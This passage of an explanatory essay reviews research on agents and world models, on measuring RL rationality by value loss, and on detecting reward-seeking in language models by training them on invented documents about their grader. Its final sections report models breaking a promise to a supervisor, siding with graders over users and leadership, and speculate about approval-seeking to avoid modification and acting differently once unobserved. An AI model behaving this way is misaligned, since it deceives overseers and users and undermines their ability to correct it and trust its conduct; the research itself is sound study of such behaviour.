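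Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows a failure rate δ. For every goal with up to n successive parts, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.8 and n = 101, this is about 0.057 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for one with δ = 0.5. Even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

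In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the environment with a low average error, even though their agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

Savage's theorem also derives probabilities from choices. It requires the agent to rank every act consistently, including impossible acts, but the agent need not be good at anything. Richens and colleagues need only the action the agent takes for each goal, and they allow some inconsistency, but they require the agent to succeed in the real environment. The gambler who is certain that a fair coin will land heads satisfies Savage's postulates but not this requirement, because the gambler would choose "more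 than 90 heads in 100 tosses" over "at most 90".

The recovered probabilities are therefore approximately true, whereas Savage's may be far from the truth. Richens and colleagues also show that, if the agent performs well only according to its own model, the same method recovers that model instead. This version resembles a representation theorem with weaker assumptions than Savage's.

The theorem has clear limits as evidence about lifetime preferences. It takes the agent's goals as given, so it doesn't show which goals the agent would choose. It assumes a fixed environment without permanent traps. It also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan or updates it on new evidence. Finally, it requires goals with several steps, because Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must reach on the next step without its choices revealing anything useful about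 the transition probabilities.

### Measuring rationality by degree

The axioms sort agents into those that satisfy them and those that don't. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that Sunehag and Hutter's axioms exclude many common algorithms, such as those that explore by ε-greedy choice. They instead measure how much value each action loses:

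loss = Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, action taken),

where Q*(s, a) is the true value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If searching is worth 0.2 to the can robot and waiting is worth 0.1, waiting loses 0.1. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 and two actions worth 1 and 0 loses 0.05 per choice on average.

Qian and colleagues call their perspective "local and immediate" because it judges one action at a time, but the measure also applies to a whole life of fixed length. This is because Q* includes future rewards, so the expected losses over an episode add up to exactly the return the agent misses by not following the best policy.

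Qian and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, a standard program, on two small navigation tasks, one driving a taxi and the other walking along a cliff. During training, the environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one. They then compared the losses in training with those in the original task. Penalising large network weights reduced the gap between the two from 35.3 to 15.1 in the taxi task and from 206.7 to 150.1 in the cliff task. The results came from five runs and varied widely, especially for the taxi. More frequent random actions in training widened the gap.

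The measure is useful for assessing a program's performance, but it doesn't replace the axioms, because it measures success instead of consistency. It also penalises sensible exploration. In the earlier two-option example, an agent that tries the unknown option and gets 0 loses 0.9, even if trying it was the best decision given what the agent knew.

The true values are often unknown in practice, so Qian and colleagues also define a version that uses the program's own estimates. This version is again close to a test of consistency, because a program that always takes the action it rates highest has a loss of zero, however bad its estimates are.

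### Do trained models pursue reward?

Sunehag and Hutter treat reward as the agent's utility. Training uses reward to adjust a network's weights, but the network may have learned to aim at something else. Since any behaviour maximises some utility function, observing that a model earns high rewards can't show whether it aims at reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, change what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. If each copy writes code in the style that the grader rewards in its documents, they call the model reward-seeking.

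The documents must describe a conflict between what the grader prefers and what somebody else prefers. If they described only the grader's taste, a model that acts to please users might treat that taste as the users' own.

To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, although the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations.

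Researchers studied OpenAI's o3 model at four stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

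| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. On one coding-style choice, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

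This is better evidence about goals than a record of high scores, because the experiment changes the model's beliefs and shows how its choices change in response. But the documents may change more than the intended beliefs, the trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks are short. Højmark and colleagues also cite signs that newer models attend to grading. For example, Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

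Even a strongly reward-seeking model need not maximise a lifetime return. Training usually scores each task separately, so the model may pursue only its current score. It may also pursue approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Such a model could act just like one that pursues reward for its own sake while a grader is present. The two would behave differently once the grader could no longer affect them, so the difference wouldn't show in a short task with a grader present.
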